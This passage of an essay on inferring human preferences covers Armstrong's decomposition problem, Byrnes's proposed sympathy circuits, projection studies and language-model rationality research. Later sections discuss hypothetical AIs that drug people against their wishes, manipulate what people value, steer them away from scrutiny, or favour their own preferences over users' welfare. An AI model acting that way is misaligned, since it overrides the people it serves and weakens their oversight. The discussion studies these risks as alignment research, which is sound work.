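People's agreement also has limits, and Armstrong and Mindermann collect many examples. One study they cite, Miller (1984), compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. The explanations differed systematically, and Miller attributed this to different cultural ideas of what a person is, rather than to differences in information or experience. If so, people learn at least some of their assumptions from their culture, and a machine that copied human assumptions would have to copy those of particular people.

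People within one culture disagree too. The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous pair of choices. In the usual version, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million first and the chance of $5 million second. Let u be the value of a prize, with nothing worth 0. A person who maximises average value makes the first choice only if

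0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million),

and the second only if the opposite holds.

This may be a mistake about small probabilities, or the person may reasonably want to avoid the regret of turning down a certain million and getting nothing. An assistant that managed the person's savings would need to know which, because it should correct a mistake but respect a preference. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) found that people disagreed about which answers were rational. When the researchers argued for one answer, some participants changed their minds.

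Asking people about themselves doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people partly overlook their own biases, and that even the order of questions can change how they describe their values. They also point out that psychologists discovered many biases only recently. People can agree on what counts as a mistake and still fail to notice mistakes. In the first chocolate sale, for example, almost everyone calls the effect a bias once they hear about the experiment, but a shopkeeper who saw one customer offer $15 would conclude that the customer liked chocolate.

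### Why agreement isn't accuracy

People who share an assumption also share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if they had judged independently. Two flatmates may both conclude that the student with ten late essays doesn't care about deadlines, and both be wrong for the same reason.

Daily life wouldn't necessarily correct the flatmates, who will predict the next late essay just as well as someone who knows that the student is an optimist. If the assumption is innate, natural selection presumably favoured it because it helped people to predict, cooperate with and compete with their neighbours. An account of people's wants can do all that without being right about what is good for them. Armstrong and Mindermann raise a related objection to the idea that biases are sensible adaptations to the environment humans evolved in. In their view, this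 idea assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as what evolution selected for, which they certainly aren't.

*Perceptual teleology* reports that expecting others to act efficiently biases how people perceive their actions, so an observer may miss some of the evidence that a person is planning badly. A machine trained to reproduce people's judgements, as language models partly are, could learn similar errors.

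The expectation of efficiency can also fail when people work together. According to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, 12-month-olds expect individuals to act efficiently but suspend this expectation when two agents coordinate to reach a shared goal. One possible reason is that partners often exaggerate or slow their movements to be easier to predict. An assistant also works with a partner, so it can make the same mistake as the robot that expects efficient coffee-making and misreads a person who is showing it the spare beans.

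## A brain-like agent that understands people by simulating them

A child who assumes that other people are like itself can learn things about what they want that their behaviour alone would not reveal. Steven Byrnes has proposed a brain mechanism that would build a version of this assumption into everyone, and programmers might one day copy it. The mechanism is hypothetical, and several of the circuits it needs have not been found. It also concerns feelings rather than plans, so it would supply only part of what a learner needs to distinguish wants from mistakes.

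### Concepts without labels

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes estimates that more than 90 percent of the brain learns from scratch during a person's life. The innate circuits in the rest of the brain have to react to things that only the learned part understands.

Suppose a friend tells the student that a professor called the essay brilliant. In the student's cortex, this news is a pattern of active neurons, and nothing marks it as praise. Some brain regions mostly handle sound and others mostly handle vision, which helps a little, but doesn't distinguish this news from news that a rival called the essay brilliant. Both consist of the same kinds of data, yet they produce different feelings. Byrnes calls this the *symbol grounding problem*. An innate circuit for sympathy can't be wired directly to the concept "that person is in pain", because each brain forms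 that concept for itself, in a place the genes can't specify in advance.

Goslings may solve a simple version of the problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches how they might learn to follow their mother. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude innate detector responds to anything roughly mother-like. Each response trains a learned predictor to treat whatever the gosling is seeing as "mother". The training then stops permanently. The genes have already fixed how the predictor's output is used, so innate circuits can make the gosling follow its mother, or follow a boot if the predictor was trained on one instead. Byrnes considers this plausible but hasn't checked it closely against research on birds.

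Pain in other people is harder to label, because no simple sight or sound reliably marks it. Byrnes suggests that the label comes from one's own pain.

### From one's own feelings to someone else's

His proposal, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), has four parts. Suppose the student meets a tutor who is having a stressful day.

The process starts with innate detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and other signs of a person. These detectors are crude, and the one for faces probably responds to any three dark blobs in a rough triangle. When a detector fires, it switches on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A conspecific is another member of the same species.

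Learned predictors let thoughts trigger the same reactions as these detectors. A predictor uses the current thoughts in the cortex to predict whether an innate reaction is about to occur, and adjusts when the prediction is wrong. Someone who has often jumped at spiders will tense up when told there is one behind them. In the same way, the flag can come on when the student only thinks about the tutor.

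The predictors also need to learn at the right moments. If a spider appears while the student is daydreaming about a holiday, a predictor that learned from whatever the student was thinking about would make the student afraid of holidays. Byrnes thinks innate circuits prevent this by pulling attention to the spider and by letting the predictor learn only while attention is on what the eyes see.

The last part applies the same trick to feelings. Normally, the cortex's model of how the body feels has to agree with signals from the body. Byrnes proposes that when the flag comes on, attention to those signals lapses for a fraction of a second, so the model can settle into whatever fits the rest of the thought, which is about the tutor. If the tutor looks tense, the pattern for stress becomes active. A predictor that learned to recognise this pattern from the student's own stress responds as usual.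 The innate circuits then receive a stress signal along with a signal that the thought is about someone else, which is enough for them to react to the tutor's stress.

Byrnes calls this *transient empathetic simulation*. Unlike ordinary empathy, it is always fast and involuntary, and it can lead to envy or gloating as easily as to concern. He concedes that even "simulation" may be too strong a word, because a learned association between the tutor's face and the idea of stress would be enough. The mechanism also conveys only feelings. If the student imagines that the tutor is looking at a saxophone, the innate circuits can't use that information, because they don't represent saxophones.

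The proposal depends heavily on when the predictor learns. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Beren Millidge, 2023) argues that empathy needs no special mechanism. A brain has to guess the reward of situations it has never encountered, and a good model of the world represents "I am being hugged" and "she is being hugged" in similar ways, so some of the reward predicted for one is also predicted for the other. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that liking tofu doesn't make people like feta once they have tasted both. Watching a hug doesn't feel like getting one, so a predictor that keeps learning will soon distinguish the two.

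Byrnes accepts that the two thoughts still overlap in meaning, since both use the concept of a hug. In his proposal, this overlap can support lasting sympathy because the predictor doesn't learn while the student is thinking about someone else's feelings. If it did, it would learn to ignore the tutor's stress, because the student's own body is calm. Everyday experience doesn't settle whether the predictor learns at such times. According to a comment under *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, a person who saw strangers punched in the stomach every day might stop wincing. That could be because the predictor had learned the difference, or because the person had learned to direct their attention elsewhere.

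Once the innate circuits can detect how someone else seems to feel, they can turn it into a reward. Byrnes describes three influences on this reward, which combine roughly as

social reward ≈ f × a × v.

Here v is the pleasure or displeasure the other person seems to feel, and a is the observer's own bodily arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake in dealing with that person. The factor f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If the tutor's displeasure is −2 and f is 1, a student with an arousal of 3 gets a reward of −6 and one with an arousal of 1 gets −2. Byrnes calls the result *Sympathy Reward* when f is positive, but the same circuit rewards the student for the tutor's displeasure when f is negative. Byrnes thinks programmers could simply keep f positive in a machine.

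### What the neuroscience supports

Byrnes is most confident about the detectors and predictors, fairly confident about the reading of other people's feelings, and least confident about the circuit that turns those feelings into rewards. The strength of the evidence follows roughly the same order. Deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a greater variety of neuron types than the cortex, as we would expect if the deep regions hold many specialised circuits and the cortex repeats a general one. Experiments on rodents have found small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that control social behaviour. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses the general division into a part that learns and a part that sets its goals, but this does not confirm any particular circuit for sympathy.

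Animals sometimes help each other in flexible ways. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and freed trapped rats they were friendly with. But he points out that these rats needn't have simulated anything. Rats may squeak in a particular way when happy, and other rats may simply find the squeak rewarding.

The more specific parts of the proposal have little direct support. In the discussion under *Social drives 2*, Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified the neurons that would mark a person as friend or enemy. He can only guess where the flag for thinking about another person is, but he suggests that researchers could search for it by finding the innate face detector, tracing the neurons it connects to, and testing each in turn.

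In *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), Heyes argues that people learn to match one another's feelings through social interaction as they grow up, and that new experience can redirect this matching and social change can break it. Byrnes also relies on learning, but his account also requires an innate switch that separates one's own feelings from other people's. If Heyes is right, a machine with the right circuit might also need something like a childhood among people who respond to its feelings.

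### Assuming that others are like oneself

An agent could use its own mind to predict people's actions as well as to understand their feelings. A commenter under *Against empathy-by-default* observes that people are hard to predict, but everyone already has hardware that is extremely good at running a human mind. The efficient way to guess what someone will do may be to imagine being in their place. An agent that did both would have a strong inductive bias toward assuming that other minds run roughly its own planner on roughly its own drives.

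Both halves of this assumption help to select a decomposition. Let p₀ be the agent's own planner. An agent that assumes the student has the same planner keeps only the reward functions that yield the student's policy:

p₀(R) = π.

This excludes the indifferent and negated decompositions, because p₀ neither ignores rewards nor works against them. An agent that pursues what it wants has to conclude that the student does too.

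The greedy decomposition's reward function can survive, however, because a competent agent with those rewards would behave exactly as the student does. The agent also has to assume that the student has familiar drives. Suppose it has n drives itself and assumes that other people have the same ones in different strengths:

R(a) = w₁f₁(a) + … + wₙfₙ(a),

where fᵢ(a) is how far action a satisfies drive i, and wᵢ is the strength of that drive. Unless one of its drives happens to reward lateness for its own sake, the agent can no longer explain the late essays by a love of handing essays in late.

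If p₀ is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, then for simple one-off choices between a and b,

log[P(a)/P(b)] = β Σᵢ wᵢ[fᵢ(a) − fᵢ(b)].

Each kind of choice gives one equation for the unknown strengths of the person's drives. An agent with five drives could work out all five strengths from how often the person makes each of five kinds of choice, as long as the equations are independent. The agent can identify what the person wants only because it assumes that the person plans the way it does and has the same set of drives.

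### When effort costs the agent nothing

A machine might misjudge people's preferences because it lacks a drive that people have. Suppose a person can eat nearby food worth 5 to them or fetch better food worth 8. The effort of fetching the better food would reduce that value to 4, so the person eats the nearby food. An agent that never tires imagines itself in the same position. It would walk any distance for the food it liked more, so it infers that the person prefers the nearby food. When it can later deliver either food, it brings the nearby one. The person gets 3 less than they would have from the better food, which would have been worth the full 8 because they wouldn't have had to fetch it.

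Watching more choices of the same kind only makes the agent more certain of the wrong answer. With β = 1, the person takes the nearby food 73 percent of the time, and the agent infers that it is worth 1 more than the better food, when it is actually worth 3 less. The error of 4 equals the effort that the agent leaves out.

The agent doesn't need to feel effort exactly as people do. If it imagines that the walk costs c, it infers that the nearby food is better by 1 − c. Any c above 1 gives the right ranking, so an agent that felt slightly more than a quarter of the person's effort would bring the right food. Rough similarity is enough here because the person values the better food much more. If that food were worth only 5.5 to the person and the walk still cost 4, the agent would need to feel more than seven eighths of the effort.

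Reading feelings could also correct the mistake. If the agent saw the person eat both foods, it might notice more pleasure at the better one. But an agent relying on this evidence alone could make the opposite error. If it could only encourage the person to go and get food, it would compare a pleasure of 8 with a pleasure of 5 and urge them to walk, leaving them with 4 instead of 5. A weary face might be a warning, but an agent that has never felt weary has no pattern of its own to match to it.

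In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes raises the same difficulty about emotions that programmers might prefer to leave out of a machine. He worries that a machine without spite might fail to recognise spite in people. He suggests that it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training, unless programmers find another way to give it the concept.

### Whether experience corrects projection

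People also mistake their own wants for other people's. Byrnes writes in *Social drives 1* (2025) that sympathetic people can try to put others in situations they themselves would enjoy, especially if they pay little attention to how others react. He presents this as a familiar fact and doesn't test it, but psychologists have studied the tendency.

In an experiment by Ross, Greene and House (1977), students decided whether to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Both those who agreed and those who refused thought that most other students would make the same choice they did. Someone who knows nothing else about other students can reasonably treat their own choice as a sample of one, but it is a mistake to keep giving that choice the same weight when better evidence arrives.

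Young children learn to make some corrections. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) had an experimenter show delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, and then ask infants for some food. The 14-month-olds mostly gave her the crackers, which they liked themselves, while the 18-month-olds tended to give her the broccoli. According to *The Nature of Empathy*, a new kind of self-understanding appears at around the same age, in the middle of the second year.

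Experience helps adults correct the bias, but not completely. Krueger and Clement (1994) asked people to estimate how many others would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality questionnaire. People who agreed with a statement themselves gave higher estimates, even when the researchers had explained the bias to them, told them the true figures after each estimate, or both. In another experiment, people's own answers affected their estimates even after they had seen 20 randomly chosen strangers all give the same answer.

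Byrnes used to explain projection as a "typical mind fallacy", a false belief that other people share one's preferences. A very intelligent machine would probably lose such a belief. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he now leans towards "cross-talk", in which one thought affects the feelings attached to another without any false belief. Someone who loves wine may know that a friend hates it and still feel good about the idea of giving the friend a bottle. Byrnes is unsure how cross-talk works, but he thinks it would be more likely than a false belief to survive in a very intelligent system.

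The two explanations differ in whether learning reduces projection. Suppose projection is an initial guess that the agent weights as heavily as four observations. After 16 real observations, the guess accounts for only a fifth of the agent's estimate, and after thousands it hardly matters. If projection is instead cross-talk of a fixed strength, it affects the agent's motives as much after thousands of observations as it did at first. Krueger and Clement found that people's stated beliefs stay biased, but this doesn't show which explanation would hold for a machine, because a better reasoner might correct those beliefs.

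Byrnes would see lasting cross-talk as partly good news. He hopes that a machine that enjoys understanding things could come to take pride in explaining them honestly to others, and he thinks projection may be part of how that happens in people. But lasting cross-talk would be a problem for a machine that has to find out what somebody else wants, because it could represent that person's preferences accurately and still want to act on its own preferences.

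An agent could also use what it knows about one person, rather than about itself, to understand another. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, contrasts imagining oneself in another's place with the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi's advice to extend the concern one feels for people nearby to those further away. A machine that never tires but had learned how one person feels about walking could apply that to the next person instead of relying on its own experience, though it would still need a reliable way to understand the first person.

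### Three ways to give a machine the labels

Programmers who wanted to copy human sympathy would have to attach labels to a machine's concepts of human emotions. Byrnes considers three ways to do this.

Programmers could give the machine emotions like ours and let it learn to recognise other people's emotions from its own, as Byrnes thinks brains do. This option most directly supplies the assumption that others are like oneself, but it fails wherever the machine's feelings differ from ours. Alternatively, the machine could watch many videos of people and form concepts that help it predict them. Programmers would then search its world-model for the concepts that correspond to emotions and label them by hand. A machine that never tires could still have a good concept of tiredness, since tired people behave differently. Programmers could also build the concepts themselves, though Byrnes suspects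 this makes little sense. Listing the emotions is easy, but connecting "embarrassed" to every face, remark and situation that goes with it requires learning.

Byrnes tentatively prefers the method of finding and labelling learned concepts. Programmers would decide which pattern is pain and which is pleasure, and so would supply the normative assumption directly. But they would have to find the right patterns, and Byrnes says that all three methods would benefit from a detailed account of human emotions that doesn't exist yet.

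Labelling also leads to what he calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose programmers train a machine to have a good reaction whenever people are pleased, using smiles and thanks as the training signal. If they keep training it, the machine will eventually reach situations where the signal is wrong, perhaps because some new technology produces smiles without pleasure, and it will learn to value the smiles. If they stop training it, its understanding will keep changing while its reactions don't. It may come to think about minds in such different terms that a reaction once tied to "pleased" no longer corresponds to anything its programmers cared about.

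A gosling can stop learning after 16 hours because its mother won't change much. Byrnes thinks a machine will mostly have to keep updating, as people do. If his theory is right, people's own bodies keep providing real examples of pain and pleasure, which correct the predictors that recognise these feelings. A machine whose labels came from programmers would have no such check unless the programmers kept inspecting it.

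Correct labels would still have no effect unless the machine applied them to people. Byrnes proposes detecting people with ordinary image and speech classifiers, in place of the brain's crude detectors. The machine would be indifferent to any people the classifiers missed, and it might look after teddy bears if the classifiers mistook them for people.

### How much has to be innate

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about neuroscience and AI safety, agrees with Byrnes that innate circuits have to be matched to learned concepts. In his version, "correlation-guided proxy matching", a crude innate detector tends to fire at the same time as a more accurate learned concept, and this correlation lets the innate circuit connect to the concept. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, which includes Cannell's replies, the two disagree about how many drives need this matching. Byrnes expects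 something like 30 separate social reactions and guesses that Cannell expects about five.

They disagree most clearly about social status. Cannell thinks children learn to seek it. On his account, infants have a general drive to control whatever affects them, which is how they learn to move their limbs. They soon find that their parents' beliefs and moods affect them a great deal, so they learn to influence those too. Byrnes thinks the desire for admiration is innate. He notes that children crave admiration very early, even when it gets them nothing. He also says he would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. He adds that the craving varies a lot between people, as hunger does, and seems to be nearly absent in some psychopaths.

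None of this is decisive, because a child's craving could be a habit that was useful with its parents and then spread to everyone else. In a similar argument about kindness, Byrnes objects that people drop most childhood habits once the habits stop being useful. The commenter he was answering replied that being nice to people remains useful almost everywhere.

The number of innate drives people have matters for an agent that understands them through itself. If Cannell is right, a machine with curiosity and a general drive for control might develop many human motives without anyone programming them, and it could then reasonably treat people as similar to itself. If Byrnes is right, every drive the programmers left out would be another chance to repeat the mistake about the food. The two are closer on the total, since Cannell thought it sounded reasonable when Byrnes guessed that a full description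 of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of simplified code.

Cannell also proposes that a machine could rely less on knowing what people want by aiming to *empower* them, meaning to keep many options open to them. An assistant that put both foods within reach wouldn't need to know which one the person preferred. Cannell argues that over long periods, giving people more options amounts to helping them get whatever they value. Byrnes objects that such a machine might not want people to give up options for the things they value, such as fun and friendship. In response, Cannell suggests fixing a date after which the machine is indifferent to how people use their power, and adding a learned model of what they want in the short term. That model would bring back the problem of telling wants from mistakes.

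### Sympathy and preference

An agent that read feelings perfectly would still have a different goal from an assistant that tries to satisfy preferences, because Sympathy Reward depends on how pleased a person seems to be. The perfectionist may be miserable during another evening of revision and still want to do it. An assistant that had correctly inferred this would help with the revision, while an agent driven by sympathy alone would take the laptop away. That agent would also take the laptop from the optimist, who really does need to stop, so it would not have to find out which student it was dealing with. It avoids the ambiguity in the theorem only because it ignores what the student wants.

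Byrnes sees this as a serious danger in a powerful AI. In *Social drives 1*, he says that sympathy gives people some motive to put an unhappy person into a machine that produces pleasant illusions, or to slip antidepressants into their drink, even if the person has refused. A very capable agent whose only motive was sympathy might drug everyone.

Sympathy Reward also depends on the agent's own thoughts, so the agent can improve its reward without helping anyone. Byrnes points out that people who find another person's suffering unpleasant can look away, decide that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter, or persuade themselves that the person is fine. The robot in an assistance game gains nothing by looking away, because its reward depends on what the person wants and what happens to them.

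Byrnes thinks that in people, a second product of the same circuit usually keeps sympathy in check. The circuit often fires when someone makes eye contact with the observer or starts a conversation, and is therefore thinking about the observer. The observer learns to want others to feel pleased with them specifically, which Byrnes calls *Approval Reward*. People are rarely pleased with someone who drugs their drink, so wanting approval leads an agent to respect what people say they want, even when it makes them temporarily unhappy. But an agent can also win approval by flattering people or changing what they approve of, and Byrnes hasn't worked out how strong each drive would have to be to keep the other under control.

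## Learning what "wanting" means from what people say

A capable learner may not need a special mechanism for understanding what people want, because people constantly talk about it. They make requests, complain, apologise and express regret, and a machine that predicted these statements would have to learn how people use words like "want" and "mistake". It could then judge the student with ten late essays as a sensible friend would, without anyone writing a model of human decision-making.

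Much of this is plausible, and language models already use words like "want" well. But a machine could learn how people talk about wants and still be wrong about what they want, or not aim to satisfy those wants.

### Speech is also behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to everything a person does, including talking. Conversation therefore can't rule out the negated decomposition, under which a student who says "I want a good mark" wants a bad one, and both speaks and plans against that goal.

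In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers assuming that people express regret accurately. Suppose a student works for a good mark and says they want one. Either they do want a good mark, or they want a bad one but act and speak as if they wanted a good one. If their speech is accurate, they want a good mark. If the student instead kept saying that they had wanted a bad mark, the same assumption would imply that they act against their own wishes.

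The assumption also excludes the other degenerate decompositions. A student with no preferences couldn't truthfully claim to want a good mark, and one who wanted to do exactly what they did couldn't truthfully regret being late. The assumption still allows stranger planners, such as one that is sensible about essays and perverse about food, but Armstrong points out that these are more complex, so a preference for simplicity now helps exclude them. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues more generally that a short assumption may be enough.

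A short assumption can still be false. Armstrong calls the one about regret "kinda" true, because its accuracy depends on factors such as whether the person is speaking privately. Suppose an optimist says "I thought I'd finish in time" after 80 percent of late essays, and a perfectionist says it after 40 percent because it sounds better than the truth. Each excuse then doubles the odds that the student is an optimist. If perfectionists also say it after 80 percent, the excuse doesn't help distinguish the two. A learner can't get these rates from a record of what students say unless it already knows which students are optimists and which are perfectionists.

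Training the learner to detect lies doesn't avoid the difficulty. A second Armstrong post, also called *Normative assumptions*, notes that people would have to label the lies, so the learner would rely on some people's biased statements to judge other people's.

People also leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, imagines someone asking an AI how to make an exotic material in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. They wouldn't think to add that the AI mustn't cover the Earth in solar panels to power the process. He also doubts that people know what they like. When someone tells him their favourite food is kale salad, he suspects they are describing how they want to appear.

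### Learning what people count as a mistake

What people say contains a lot of information about which behaviour they regard as irrational. People don't think it irrational to prefer cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because they accept that the time of day matters. Armstrong concludes that rationality is largely a theory about what shouldn't matter. He thinks people get much of this theory from the stories they tell about themselves, which contain a few rich emotions, such as shame and joy, rather than many small preferences. People treat an isolated preference as a quirk. A machine could learn much of this theory from enough conversations, though it would learn the views of the people it listened to.

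Programmers already supply such judgements, often without noticing. *Is my result wrong*, another post by Armstrong, gives the example of a clickbait detector. To train it, programmers collect headlines that people click on but wouldn't really want to read. In doing so they decide which clicks are mistakes, though they may think they are just gathering data. Armstrong expects such judgements to work in familiar situations but generalise badly to strange ones.

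### Whether different learners would find the same concept

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that a wide range of learners will learn the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. On Wentworth's account, a good abstraction of something keeps the information about it that matters far away. The position and shape of a water bottle affect things across the room, while the exact motion of each molecule mostly doesn't. People care about bottles and essays rather than quantum fields, so if the hypothesis is right, a machine would probably already have concepts for many of the things they care about.

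"Wanting" may be such a concept too. Biologists say that the bacterium *E. coli* tries to reach sugar. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and when the concentration falls it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. People describe markets and neural networks in similar terms. If one concept helps with such different things, a machine might well discover it. But Wentworth says nobody knows how to derive a bacterium's goals from its chemistry, and everyone who finds the description natural is human, so the concept may be specific to human brains.

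A commenter under *Is my result wrong* compares values to the files on a computer. A full simulation of the computer's atoms wouldn't need the concept of a file, and an argument like Armstrong's would seem to imply that computers have no files. In practice, we can define files as whatever appears when someone opens the file viewer. The commenter suggests a similarly rough definition of values, as whatever people's actions serve better than most alternative actions would. This may be a good definition, but it is also a normative assumption, because it assumes that people mostly succeed in pursuing what they want.

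Several abstractions of the same person may also be useful. A world-model could represent the student as a bundle of competing habits, as a body that needs sleep and sugar, or as a single agent made up of the student, a laptop and a calendar, and each could predict something well. When the student goes to the party on Thursday, one model may imply that they wanted to go, and another that they wanted to stay home but gave in to temptation, even though both describe the same events.

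*Goodhart*, a post by Charlie Steiner, therefore argues that inferring preferences requires choosing a model of people, and that a machine should learn how people want it to model them. Speech is then useful in a different way, because the student can choose between the two descriptions by saying "I gave in." But the machine needs some way of interpreting people before it can learn how they want to be interpreted. A brain-like learner might have a head start, because animals seem to have treated each other as having aims long before language existed.

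### What language models learned about human decisions

Language models are the best existing test of how much a system can learn from text about what people want. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) tested whether five models could predict people's choices and infer preferences from choices.

To test prediction, the researchers used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. Each model predicted what a person would choose. The researchers compared these predictions with people's actual choices and with the choices of a simple rule that always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff.

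The other test came from an experiment by Jern and colleagues. Participants ranked 47 choices between groups of items by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. For example, choosing one candy over two others together suggests a stronger liking than choosing it over just one. The language models compared the choices two at a time, and the results were combined into a ranking. The table gives correlations when the models reasoned step by step.

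| Model | Predictions and the payoff rule | Predictions and people's actual choices | Inferences about candy and people's inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.97 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the payoff rule, so most of the models greatly overestimated how closely people follow it. The method could exaggerate the gap, because a model that always names the more popular gamble looks more consistent than a group of people who split 60 to 40. But the researchers also asked the models what share of people would choose each gamble, and found similar results. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

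The models reproduced people's inferences much better. Jern and colleagues had found that people interpret each other's choices as almost perfectly rational, and the models did much the same. The models had apparently learned how people explain behaviour better than how people behave. Liu and colleagues suggest that one cause may be training on edited text, from which writers and editors have removed many mistakes.

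All five models date from the first half of 2024, and current ones may predict people better. Binz and Schulz had already fine-tuned a language model on these gambles, and it predicted people's choices well, so training can help. But nobody has a similar record of what people wanted, so a model could match people's inferences perfectly and still mistake the optimist for a perfectionist.

### From knowing to caring

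A machine can understand what people want without serving those wants, just as a fraudster may understand exactly what a victim wants. *Value Leakage* (2026) gives some evidence of this gap in language models. The researchers asked models to score activities by their own preferences and, separately, by how good each would be for the user's welfare and reputation, then compared both scores with how often the models selected each activity. Where the selections were biased, the models' own preferences usually explained them better than the welfare scores did, and the welfare scores typically added nothing significant after the researchers controlled for those preferences. The two scores were strongly correlated, so the study couldn't rule out that the models were trying to help.

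A brain-like learner would probably acquire the concept of wanting from speech too, since it would hear people talk and learn to predict what they say. It would also watch people act, which could correct a tendency to predict that they will act more rationally than they do. Developers train language models to produce answers that people approve of, so the human concept of helping shapes the models' behaviour fairly directly. But in a brain-like AGI, programmers would still have to find that concept and connect it to the reward function, as they would with concepts of emotions.

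### A simple idea in a flawed picture of minds

Even if programmers made that connection, it might not last. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, May 2026) argues that the everyday concept of wanting belongs to a mistaken picture of how minds work. On his account, we say that someone wants a result when we can't predict their movements but can predict where those movements lead. If a friend reaches for a mug, we don't foresee every turn of the wrist, but we expect the friend to drink the coffee. Byrnes adds that we treat the want as if nothing had caused it.

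Byrnes thinks helpfulness, empowerment and manipulation are simple ideas in this picture. Empowering Ahmed means letting his will bring about what he wants. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him.

Every want has causes, such as hunger, upbringing or last week's conversation. The better an observer can predict people, the less it needs the idea of an uncaused will. A very capable AGI would see the student's wish for a good mark as something that changes predictably with what others say. It would still know what people call manipulation, but it might not use that concept to plan a conversation. Similarly, people at NASA can see the moon seem to follow them home, but they don't use that impression to plan a flight.

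Byrnes couldn't find a better definition that would separate good advice from manipulation, since both can change what a person wants. One option is to require that the AI not care what people end up wanting. But Byrnes wants an AGI to explain difficult truths, and he doubts it could do that without caring whether people understand them, which affects what they want. Another option is to let people judge which conversations are acceptable. He fears that an AGI with some other strong goal would then gradually shift people's standards while thinking of itself as giving helpful advice. He notes that people do something similar when they read *How to Win Friends and Influence People*.

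Several replies try to preserve the ordinary concepts. One commenter describes deception without mentioning free will. In this account, one agent tells another something false or incomplete, and the other acts on the resulting mistake in a way that serves the first agent's preferences. This covers Bob and the button, but not an AI that changes what the student cares about by telling the student only relevant truths.

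Max Harms has proposed penalising an AI for changing people's values, which he distinguishes from their plans. Telling someone that the shop is closed changes their plan, while telling them intense stories about the suffering of pigs may change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection to the proposal, but he doesn't know how to give a brain-like AGI such an abstract goal. The AI also needs the right decomposition before it can apply the distinction. An AI that mistook the perfectionist for an optimist would think it was correcting a mistake about deadlines when it was changing what the student valued.

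Wentworth argues that non-manipulation may have a precise definition that any general intelligence would need. An intelligent system solves big problems by splitting them into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could overwrite the goals of the others, the system would fail, so a working AGI must somehow prevent this. Byrnes replies that people don't have such separate parts, and instead keep the larger goal in mind while they work on a smaller one. Wentworth admits that his argument doesn't provide the definition.

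Abram Demski prefers to ask which changes of mind a person regards as legitimate. He starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*, by which people should trust their own future opinions:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x.

Someone who learns that they will consider a claim 70 percent likely tomorrow should consider it 70 percent likely today. This principle fails if they expect to be drunk or deceived tomorrow, and Demski calls such changes illegitimate. Many people refuse heroin because they see the change it would make to their desires as illegitimate, although they know they would enjoy it and want more. Distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate changes describes the student's point of view better than a rule against influence does, but Demski expects legitimacy to be as complex as human values.

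Another commenter thinks people could judge well enough what counts as manipulation. They could instruct an obedient AI to tell them about anything they might consider manipulative, and then object to it. Someone replied that an AI with other goals could steer people away from asking. The proposal therefore works best if following instructions is already the AI's strongest motivation, which is the kind of motivation Byrnes is trying to work out how to build.

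### Preferences that depend on how they were formed

Manipulation would be easier to define if each person had a fixed reward function that an AI could discover and leave alone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumption that a reward function can represent human preferences. It points out that people hold values they can't measure on a single scale, and that they construct some preferences rather than recall existing ones.

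Wentworth's work on financial markets shows how a system can choose sensibly without having a single reward function. Suppose one trader keeps three quarters of their wealth in Apple shares and the rest in Google, another does the reverse, and together they hold 150 shares of each. If they are equally rich, one Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trades left the first trader with five sixths of the wealth, one Apple share trades for two Google shares. The market holds the same shares in both cases, but their relative price depends on those earlier trades. Yet Wentworth notes that nobody can make easy money from an ideal market like this.

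A person may be similar. The student cares about both the essay and the party, and a conversation with a tutor or a friend may decide which matters more that evening. The student may stay in if an assistant asks "Will you be proud of this essay?" before asking about the party, and go out if it asks in the other order. In either case the assistant's question helped create the preference, and the student's answer need not be a mistake about a preference that already existed. An assistant rewarded for satisfying preferences therefore has a reason to encourage ones that are easy to satisfy, such as contentment with a hasty essay.

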